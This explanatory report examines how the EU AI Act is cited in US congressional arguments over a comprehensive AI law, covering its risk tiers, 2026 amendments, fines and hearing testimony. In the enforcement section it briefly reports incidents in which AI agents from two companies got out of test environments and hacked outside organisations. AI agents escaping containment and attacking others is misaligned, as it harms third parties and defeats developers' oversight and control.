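# The EU AI Act in US congressional arguments over comprehensive AI law

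## What the EU AI Act requires and what Congress was deciding

The European Union adopted the EU AI Act in 2024 to govern artificial intelligence across most sectors of the economy. The law sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and imposes heavier duties on riskier uses. The United States has no federal equivalent, and since 2023 members of Congress and their witnesses have argued over whether it should. Supporters have cited the European law to show that a legislature can regulate AI broadly, while opponents have cited it to show the burdens such a law imposes. Much of that argument depends on details of the law, such as who has to certify what and which duties already apply.

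The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, the Council (the member states' ministers) approved it on 21 May, and it was signed on 13 June. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its duties start later.

### Bans, high-risk systems and a separate chapter on models

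The Act's strictest category covers practices that it bans outright. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, lists those banned by the original law. They include social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character), emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.

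High-risk systems are the most heavily regulated of those the Act allows. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education, policing and migration. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, as in robot-assisted surgery.

Lighter duties apply where the danger is deception. Providers must ensure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and those who publish synthetic images, audio or video must make them identifiable as synthetic. Spam filters and the AI in video games carry no duties under this scheme.

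General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act because one model can serve thousands of uses and so is hard to rank by use. Their providers must keep technical documentation, summarise the content they used for training and comply with EU copyright law. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Congressional Research Service cites a count that found many models had exceeded that threshold by May 2025.

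Providers may rely on the code of practice that accompanies this chapter to show how they comply, once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, describes such codes in its recitals as having "limited legal effect". Following one does not create a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a company has met its duties.

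### A tool that sorts job applications

Suppose a software company sells employers a program that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Most of the duties fall on the provider.

The program is almost certainly high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Act's list covers tools that analyse and filter job applications, including by screening CVs. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance explains that such systems are high-risk because they may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

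The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but a ranking tool would be unlikely to qualify. The European Commission concludes that a similar system, which matches candidates with vacancies, cannot use the exemption because its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification, so leaving the final decision to a recruiter would not exempt the tool either.

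Before selling the program, the company would have to set up a process for managing risks, train and test on data of adequate quality, write detailed technical documentation, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would also have to provide for record-keeping and human oversight, and have a quality management system, which small firms may simplify.

To check whether the program marks down applicants of one ethnic origin, the company needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The amended Act permits this use where synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, provided that the company keeps the data secure, shares it with nobody and deletes it after correcting the bias.

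A high-risk system must then pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. The provider of a hiring tool does this assessment itself, without an outside body. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that a self-learning system makes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in advance.

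The company does not have to meet any of these high-risk duties yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and a program already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

### Who checks, how far the Act reaches and what a breach costs

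Providers assess their own AI systems for the listed uses, except in biometrics, where they may need outside assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43* text, the provider of a facial recognition system may assess it internally only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards European bodies write to detail the law's requirements, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, the provider must go to a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to certify products. AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure for that product, which may or may not involve an outside body. The 2026 amendments clarify that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other listed uses without a new law.

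Once an AI system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for supervising it. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and, under the 2026 amendments, most systems that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office would therefore supervise a hiring assistant that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would normally supervise the same product from a start-up that licensed the model.

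Article 2 of the Act, as AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces it, covers any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone in the EU uses their system's output. For example, it applies to a Chicago recruiter whose software ranks applicants for a client in Madrid. The Act exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and those solely for scientific research.

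These provisions concern business with a European connection. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. It is de facto when companies apply those rules everywhere and de jure when other legislatures copy them.

The maximum fine depends on the breach:

- For a banned practice it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.
- For breaches of the high-risk duties it is €15 million or 3%.
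- For giving authorities incorrect or misleading information it is €7.5 million or 1%.

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. Since July 2026, the lower figure has also applied to "small mid-caps", the firms just above them in size, except for banned practices. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion that sold a non-compliant hiring tool could be fined up to €30 million, and a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million up to €3 million. For general-purpose models, Article 101 separately allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% ceiling does not apply to these models as such.

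### The dates as adopted and as they now stand

The Act phases in over several years. A simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed part of the schedule when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The table compares the dates set in 2024, as summarised in KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), with the current dates in the amending law and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

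| Part of the Act | Start date as adopted in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | In force; two further bans since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | In force; generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
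| High-risk systems, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Starts 2 August 2028 |

The European Union delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for products. In the amending law's recitals, it blames late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which together threatened to raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. It also acknowledges that the compliance burden had been "heavier than expected".

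Besides the delay, the package added two bans, one on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one covering child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them by selling a system for that purpose, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses these additions and maintains that nothing already in force was rolled back. That is nearly right, but the package weakened one existing duty. Companies had been obliged since February 2025 to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now need only take measures to support that understanding.

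The Congressional Research Service briefing dates from June 2025, before the rules for high-risk systems were delayed, so it gives their original date of August 2026. It also wrongly places most transparency duties in August 2025 and the lowest tier of fines at 1.5% of turnover, errors unrelated to the delay.

Enforcement is only beginning. National authorities gained their powers on 2 August 2026, but each member state has to set up its authority first, as the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) notes. The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on the same day, and may use it first against two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies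 as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the planned investigations to a series of incidents in which the companies' AI agents got out of test environments and hacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Whether the Act covers such incidents is open to dispute. It exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as temporary testing outside the laboratory to gather data on a system's intended use. That definition fits an accidental break-out poorly. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers had already contested the Act's reach in October, when *‘AI must remain under human direction’*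 (Constantin, 2026) covered the AI Office's inquiry.

### One comprehensive law or several narrow ones

Congress has been choosing between a comprehensive AI law and a set of narrow ones. A comprehensive law would govern AI across many sectors and uses in a single statute, as the EU AI Act does. Narrow laws each address one harm or sector and leave the rest to existing agencies. For example, the EU amended its general AI law to ban tools for making intimate deepfakes, while Congress passed a separate statute in 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images shared without consent.

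According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of a broad federal law expect it to help innovation by reducing legal uncertainty for developers and raising public trust. Opponents say that companies are already regulating themselves, that existing law covers many of the risks, and that new rules would slow American firms competing with foreign rivals and hurt small companies most. A third group sees no need to choose between regulation and innovation and prefers targeted rules that vary with the technology and its application.

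The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill before the 2023–24 Congress, would have reached across sectors by making large companies assess the impact of automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and credit. Unlike the EU AI Act, it would not have banned particular uses. Of the hundreds of bills since 2017 that mention artificial intelligence, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half of them as parts of spending or defence legislation. None of these laws created broad powers to regulate AI.

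The debate has run as follows:

- May 2023: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, in one of a run of hearings that year on how to regulate AI. A bipartisan Senate working group later holds nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" with industry, academics and civil society.
- May 2024: the working group publishes its roadmap, a list of areas of consensus that is meant to complement the committees' work. The Council approves the EU AI Act the same month.
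- December 2024: a 24-member bipartisan House task force issues 89 recommendations. It favours regulation sector by sector and an incremental approach, which sets it apart from the European model.
- May to July 2025: the House passes a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws, and the Senate strikes it out by 99 votes to 1.
- 2026: members put forward several bills on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. None had become law by early December.

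## The case for treating the Act as a model

Americans who have praised the EU AI Act in Congress have mostly cited it to argue that a legislature can regulate AI, that sorting AI by risk is a sound way to do it, and that common rules across the Atlantic would save companies money. Few have proposed copying the Act. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a legislature can pass a badly designed law.

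### Europe as proof that a legislature can act

At a House subcommittee hearing on 21 May 2025, Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited Europe's example in attacking the ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the full committee had approved a week earlier. She said her Republican colleagues were complaining about Europe's technology laws, and she granted that those laws were imperfect. "But at least they had the guts to do something," she said, according to the hearing transcript, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026).

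Trahan was talking about European technology law in general, including privacy and online safety, and she contrasted it with Congress's own record. The committee had worked on a bipartisan privacy bill, which she said Republican leaders killed after large technology companies lobbied against it. Later in the hearing she said "we can learn a lot from Europe's going first" and asked whether Congress would do so as it wrote a national AI framework. She did not name any provision of the AI Act that she wanted to adopt.

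Senators had drawn the same contrast two years earlier, when the Act was still a draft, at the Judiciary subcommittee hearing of 16 May 2023 where Sam Altman testified. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, noted that the European Parliament was already working on an AI law and said of social media that "Europe is ahead of us", according to the U.S. Senate transcript. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said Congress must not be as late on generative AI as it had been on social media. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed that the EU was ahead and complained that the United States still had no federal privacy law.

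The Act shows that a large democratic legislature can debate and pass a broad AI law. It is less clear whether that makes it a good precedent for Congress. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told the 2025 hearing that he "couldn't agree more" with Trahan about learning from Europe. His lesson was that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately, which he saw as a reason to support the moratorium.

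### Risk tiers as sound design

In 2023, Coons asked whether the EU's direction was the right one. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, answered that the approach "makes a ton of sense". IBM was urging Congress to adopt what it called precision regulation, which meant regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Congress would define which uses are high-risk and impose the strictest rules on those. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for the riskier uses, assess the system's impact, including by testing for bias. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, pressed the witnesses for concrete rules, Montgomery pointed to the Act's list of banned uses.

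This is the most specific praise the Act received at the hearing, and it came from a company with an interest in regulating by use, because that approach puts few duties on a technology company until someone applies its product to something risky. Montgomery also resisted the idea of a new agency, though she later told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine a need for one.

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that regulating AI according to its use could work. She said a person can ask the same AI tool for a joke or for something like election fraud, so it is hard to know in advance which use the law should regulate. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained the technical problem in Roll Call's *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US* (2023). He said that for most of the previous decade,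 a system trained to identify cats was useful only for identifying cats, whereas ChatGPT could give medical advice or write a screenplay.

The EU came to share this worry. Its original proposal predated ChatGPT, and by the time Allen spoke, the European Parliament had added separate requirements for generative systems. These grew into the final Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The Act is good evidence that legislators can define risk tiers in law, but its own drafters concluded that tiers were not enough.

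The senators also had a more demanding option than the EU Act, which has never required a licence to release a general-purpose model. Altman wanted safety tests before release, independent audits, and a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, backed licensing and compared it to the permission needed to build a nuclear plant.

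### Common rules and the cost of compliance

At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, said that companies do not want to train 190 large models to satisfy every country's rules, because training each one is expensive and uses a great deal of energy. He was arguing for an international AI agency and did not suggest that the United States adopt Europe's law.

At the 2025 hearing, people with a commercial stake made similar arguments. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, an investment firm with offices in the United States, London and Berlin, asked for "interoperable" rules. His firm had invested in both Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral. Heather said that large companies can usually afford to comply with several sets of rules, while small and medium-sized ones are locked out of foreign markets. He concluded that the United States should stop the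 EU Act from spreading, but his premise would equally support harmonisation with Europe.

None of the three put a figure on the savings, which would vary by company. An American firm that sells AI in Europe must already meet the Act's requirements there, so a matching federal law would add little to its costs. A firm with only American customers would bear the full cost of the new rules and gain nothing from the match. Any savings would last only as long as both legislatures kept their laws aligned.

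### European negotiators in Washington

European legislators made the case for the Act in person. The most active was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament who led the Parliament's negotiations on the law. In 2021 he contacted Jerry McNerney, the California Democrat who then co-chaired the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, to find out how American policymakers viewed AI. McNerney told Roll Call that members and their staff had shown great interest in the subject but attendance at caucus meetings fell sharply after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

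Tudorache thought Europe had prepared better than the United States. He had arranged briefings for his fellow legislators on how AI would affect everything "from agriculture to space exploration", and the number who understood the issue grew until Parliament could pass a draft. In the United States, he said, only a handful of legislators understood the issue until ChatGPT came out.

He returned in September 2023 to see members of Congress, the White House and the State Department, and found "a driving energy in Congress that I never saw before". His main argument, in Axios' *An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington* (2023), was that the EU had relied on a voluntary code of conduct to deal with misinformation on social media and realised six or seven years later that the code had achieved nothing. He expected the voluntary commitments that AI companies had just made to the White House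 to fall short too.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had recently said that the EU moved too fast. Tudorache replied that it had moved "just in time" and predicted that in Washington "the end result will not be very different from ours", though perhaps more sectoral. A 2024 Washington Post opinion piece also argued that US authorities would probably copy much of Europe's approach, and called him "the smartest politician on AI", according to Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU's regulation of AI*.

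After EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, members of both parties expressed renewed urgency, according to George Washington University's *Europe's AI Act Draws Attention to Congress' Timeline for Action* (2023). But when a delegation from the European Parliament visited in early 2024, almost every US official it met said that federal privacy rules were needed, and the German Marshall Fund's *Tech Policy in Transition* noted that no promising privacy bill existed at the time. Tudorache was right that Americans preferred a sectoral approach, but his larger prediction has not come true so far, as Congress has passed no general AI law.

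### The Thune-Klobuchar bill

In November 2023 John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act with two more senators from each party. This was the closest senators came to the EU Act's structure in this period, although Thune, the bill's lead sponsor, disliked the EU Act. The bill appeared to be one of the first with actual text for regulating AI broadly across industries, according to Inside Global Tech's *Bipartisan group of senators introduce new AI transparency legislation* (2023).

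The bill sorted important AI systems into two classes. R Street Institute's *Sen. Klobuchar pushes risk-based AI rules at hearing on economic growth* describes "critical-impact" systems as those that implicate critical infrastructure, criminal justice, national security or biometric data. Developers would have had to self-certify that these systems met federal testing standards. "High-impact" systems were those built to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things such as housing. They would have needed only transparency reports. Large internet platforms would also have had to tell users when generative AI had created content.

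Much of this resembles the EU Act. The bill and the Act both single out sensitive uses, let most providers certify their own systems, and add a lighter disclosure duty for synthetic content. But the bill would have imposed much lighter duties on its lower class of systems than the EU imposes on systems used for comparable decisions about people, such as those in hiring and education. It also put national security in its top class, whereas the EU Act exempts systems used exclusively for that purpose. The bill's table of contents, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), has no section banning particular uses.

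Thune did not credit Europe when he introduced the bill on the Senate floor. His speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (Thune, 2023), criticised the EU for pressing ahead with a "heavyhanded regulatory regime" and then described the bill as a "tiered, risk-based framework". The resemblance more likely has an American source. Adam Thierer, an R Street analyst, wrote that the bill built on the AI risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, issued in January 2023.

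The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024 (Office of Senator John Thune, 2024), but it did not become law. By June 2025 Thune was majority leader and expected some form of freeze on state AI rules to pass. He was still asking for a "light touch" (Axios, *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*, 2025), the phrase he had used in 2023 when presenting his own bill. He, at least, saw risk tiers as compatible with light regulation, and objected to Europe's rules because their duties were too heavy.

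### A 2026 draft beside the Act

In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They were an unlikely pair on this subject because Obernolte had criticized the EU's risk categories in 2023. He complained that they required a company to get "a permission slip from the government to use AI", although most providers of high-risk systems certify themselves.

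The draft's main regulatory provisions concern frontier developers, so their closest counterpart is the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The table compares that chapter with the description of the draft in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | EU chapter on general-purpose models | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
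| Who is covered | Any provider that puts a model on the EU market | Developers with revenue above $50 million; most of the heavier duties apply only to "large" ones |
| Audits | Provider assesses its own risks; the Commission can investigate | Licensed independent auditor within a year of enactment, then every six months, for large developers |
| Approval before release | None | None; developer publishes a report by the time of release |
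| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |

Both texts use computing power to identify the most important models, and both require developers to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The American draft's threshold is ten times higher, so it would not cover some models that have systemic-risk duties under the EU Act. Its fines would also usually be smaller. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU maximum is $300 million, and a single continuing violation would have to last 300 days to draw the same fine under the American draft.

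The draft goes further on audits than the EU Act, which requires no independent auditor for models. A large developer would have to give an outside auditor access to unredacted material, and the auditor would judge whether the developer's efforts to prevent catastrophe were adequate. The draft would also create a channel for reporting catastrophic risks that arise when a large developer uses its models internally. The EU Act's reach over internal use is disputed.

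The draft has no equivalent of the EU's high-risk tier, so a company selling software that ranks job applicants would face none of the duties the EU attaches to such a tool. Its only employment provision requires employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor.

The resemblance to the EU chapter does not show that Trahan and Obernolte borrowed from it. The Future of Privacy Forum traces the frontier provisions to laws in California and New York and a bill then awaiting signature in Illinois, and its analysis does not mention Europe. In the remarks it quotes, the sponsors talk about the need for both parties to write AI policy together. A year earlier, Trahan had urged Congress to learn from Europe, but the text she helped write follows American state legislation much more closely.

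### What the EU's own revisions do to the case

An opponent can fairly ask why Congress should copy a law that the EU itself has had to delay and simplify. On the high-risk tier, Schumer's view that Europe moved too fast has held up better than Tudorache's view that it moved just in time, because the EU set a starting date before the technical standards were ready.

*Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reported in March 2025, before the changes were made, that some European legislators who had helped to shape the Act were worried about proposals to weaken it. They thought a retreat would be a concession to American pressure and little evidence of whether the rules were sound. American pressure cannot be the whole explanation, since late standards and slow national authorities would have been practical problems under any US president.

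The revisions weaken Trahan's argument less. She had called Europe's laws imperfect more than a year before the amendments took effect, and a country that legislates second can learn from the first's mistakes as well as its successes. Congress could, for instance, wait for technical standards before setting a date for companies to meet them. But this is a stronger reason to study the Act than to adopt its text.

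The EU kept the risk tiers when it revised the Act, so the revisions do not refute that idea, but they leave it largely untested because no company has yet had to comply with the full high-risk duties. The revisions weaken the case for common rules more. If Congress had copied the 2024 text, American companies would have faced high-risk duties from August 2026, sixteen months before their European competitors.

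The delay did not change the dates for the chapter on general-purpose models, so it is a weak argument against a bill like the Great American AI Act draft. But enforcement of that chapter has barely begun, and Congress does not yet have results to learn from.

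## The case for treating the Act as a warning

Opponents of a comprehensive AI law have cited the EU AI Act as an example of regulating a technology too early and too broadly. They argue that Europe writes rules before anyone has shown harm, labels too many uses high-risk, burdens small firms most and fines American companies. If Congress copied this approach, they say, American companies would slow down and China would take the lead. Republicans on the House and Senate commerce committees made many of these arguments between 2023 and 2025, with help from business groups and free-market think tanks.

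### From precaution to losing the race

Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce made most of this argument at the House hearing of 21 May 2025. He said that Europe often regulates before there is a well-documented need, and that the EU had added a new layer of rules without checking what existing law already covered. He also thought the EU had put far too many applications in the high-risk category, and he worried about ordinary business tools, such as software that helps nurses, accountants and call centres.

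Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the hearing, feared that heavy rules could mean "the next great American company never makes it". Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the full House Committee on Energy and Commerce, imagined American developers sending their algorithms to an agency like the Food and Drug Administration and waiting for approval "while China is just turning them out", according to the committee's transcript.

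Contrary to Heather's claim, the European Commission did look for gaps before it proposed the law. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence for the Commission and found that AI was already affecting fundamental rights, most visibly through discrimination, and that weak civil liability rules made its safety risks worse. The Commission may still have chosen a poor remedy.

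His complaint about the high-risk label is harder to settle. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, reviewed 106 business systems, classified 18% as high-risk and could not classify another 40%. These results are better evidence that the rules are unclear than that they cover too much. Heather's examples included accounting software and customer-service tools, which are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and software for nurses, which could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device.

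The comparison with China also overlooks China's own AI rules. Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, pointed out at the hearing that China had issued rules for generative AI in 2023, with exemptions for organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. China has been catching up while regulating, so having rules cannot by itself determine which country leads.

### Existing law first, then narrow acts

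Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, has drawn the comparison with Europe more often than almost anyone else in Congress. In September 2023, when the Act was still a draft, he warned that the EU was "charging toward heavy-handed regulation" and proposed that Congress "pause before we regulate". He argued in the committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth* that many existing laws apply to AI. The Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination whether or not a computer is involved, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act protects the data that credit agencies hold.

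Cruz wants Congress to legislate only where existing law leaves a gap. His model is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which he wrote with Amy Klobuchar. It penalises people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within two days of a victim's request. In his opening statement in May 2025, Guthrie also praised it as a narrow law for a specific harm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute added that consumer protection and civil rights law already apply to AI, and quoted the Massachusetts attorney general in support.

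Cruz's objection extends well beyond European-style rules. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he told the committee in July 2024 that AI legislation should be "incremental and targeted" and that its markup that day was taking the first steps in following the Europeans. The committee approved the Thune-Klobuchar bill at that markup, so his criticism covered a bill that Thune, its Republican sponsor, had presented as an alternative to the European approach.

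He went further on 8 May 2025, asking in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) whether the country would keep its entrepreneurial tradition or adopt "the command and control policies of Europe". He attacked even government guidance on best practice. IAPP's *A view from DC* observed that he now seemed to oppose testing regimes that others would call light-touch. In September he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that obstruct their use of AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, he promised that conduct illegal without AI would remain illegal with it.

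The main weakness of this approach is that it responds after harm has occurred. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the House hearing that lawsuits are slow and expensive and that some harms cannot be repaired. She cited a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act but noted that it helps victims only once the images are online.

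### Where the cost figures come from

Guthrie said a company would need €330,000 to comply with just one of the Act's requirements, and Heather repeated the figure. It comes from Renda and colleagues, who estimated that it could cost a firm "up to" that amount to set up a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant.

*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, puts the full cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Only providers of high-risk AI systems need one, and only those starting from nothing pay the whole sum. Guthrie was right that the figure covered a single requirement, but he gave the top of the range without those conditions.

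The cost estimate had already grown in Europe. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, put the cost for a small business at up to €400,000, probably by adding a year's maintenance to the top estimate. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, then wrote of "at least" €400,000. He calculated that this would cut profits by 40% at an average small or medium-sized firm, which he assumed had a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. On the same assumptions, the low estimate would take 19% of one year's profit and maintenance about 7% every year after that, which are still serious costs for a small company.

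The Commission's estimates were much smaller, and critics had reason to distrust them. A draft table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* listed the one-off cost of meeting the main requirements as €6,000 to €7,000 per application. The Commission's internal review board gave that draft a negative opinion, though it accepted a revised version. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left out the cost of a quality management system because most companies making AI already had one. Start-ups are the least likely to have such a system already.

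*AI Act*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, cites the Commission's conclusion that most small firms would not face these costs because they do not make high-risk systems. *The AI Act*, from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, supported regulation but warned that high compliance costs could cripple such firms. On this evidence, the burden falls hard on a minority of small firms.

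Thierer and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, both quoted a Wall Street Journal article saying that European businesses spend 40% of their IT budgets on complying with regulations. The figure came from a survey that Amazon Web Services (AWS) commissioned from the consultancy Strand Partners. The surveyed companies estimated it themselves, according to AWS's *Building trust in AI* (2025), and it covers all kinds of compliance. Fortune's *Two-tier AI economy is emerging between startups and corporations* (2025) reported that the survey also included companies in Britain and Switzerland, where the Act is not domestic law.

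AWS, which sells AI services in Europe, used the survey's results to ask governments for lower compliance costs. According to Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake*, the survey also found that the share of European businesses consistently using AI rose from about 33% to 42% in a year. The survey's finding that 68% of businesses struggled to understand their duties under the Act is more relevant to the argument in Congress. Businesses unsure about regulation planned to invest 28% less in AI than those that understood it, although the survey cannot show that the uncertainty caused the difference.

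### Perfect data and permission in advance

When Guthrie asked which European rules went too far, the investor Marc Bhargava named Article 10. He said it required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors, and complete", and that he had probably never seen a dataset without errors. That was a fair criticism of the 2021 proposal, which used this wording, but the EU relaxed the requirement before the law passed. The Act as adopted requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

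Guthrie's comparison to an FDA for algorithms does not fit most of the Act, which relies heavily on self-certification. Outside bodies do check many medical devices in the EU, but American manufacturers often need the FDA's permission to sell those devices at home. The Act can still delay a high-risk system without requiring an official to approve it, because the provider must finish its paperwork before selling the system.

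Cruz has described Europe's early internet policy the same way. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, from September 2025, he said that Europe had chosen a "heavy-handed prior approval regulatory approach" while President Clinton kept regulation light. But the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 barred member states from requiring prior authorisation for online services. Europe's 1995 data protection law provided for checks before especially risky data processing, but it did not create a general permit system.

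After the May 2025 Senate hearing, Cruz told Fox Business that all four witnesses had agreed a heavy-handed European approach would be disastrous (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). One of the witnesses, Sam Altman, used the word "disastrous" to describe requiring government approval before a model's release, according to a summary quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. The EU Act does not require such approval, though the licensing Altman had proposed in 2023 would have.

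### Who receives Europe's fines

Bilirakis said that American companies had paid 83% of all fines under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and asked whether the AI Act would be used the same way. Heather expected that it would, saying Europe had "fallen in love with fines" and sometimes imposed them without identifying any harm.

The figure is plausible as a share of the total value of fines. The law firm DLA Piper counted €5.88 billion in GDPR fines from 2018 to January 2025. Eight fines on four American companies (Meta, Amazon, LinkedIn and Uber) made up about €3.9 billion of that, or two-thirds. Smaller fines on American firms bring the share above 70%, though the exact result depends on which penalties one counts. But "paid" is too strong, because companies had appealed against several of the largest fines. Heather himself noted that European courts had annulled or reduced some penalties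 against American firms.

American companies' large share of GDPR fines does not show that Europe singles them out. GDPR fines can rise with worldwide turnover, and most of the largest companies handling Europeans' personal data are American. Chinese-owned TikTok has also received two of the ten largest fines. Showing discrimination would require comparing penalties for similar breaches by American and European companies of similar size. The AI Act also ties its maximum fines to turnover, so American companies could again account for most of the total fined, even under an even-handed regulator.

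### How large is the gap between the two economies?

Cruz's favourite evidence is economic growth. He says that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger, which he attributes to technology and shale energy. Guthrie said that the two economies were the same size in 2008 and that the gap is now about 75%. He blamed Europe's privacy law for a large part of the gap, though not all of it.

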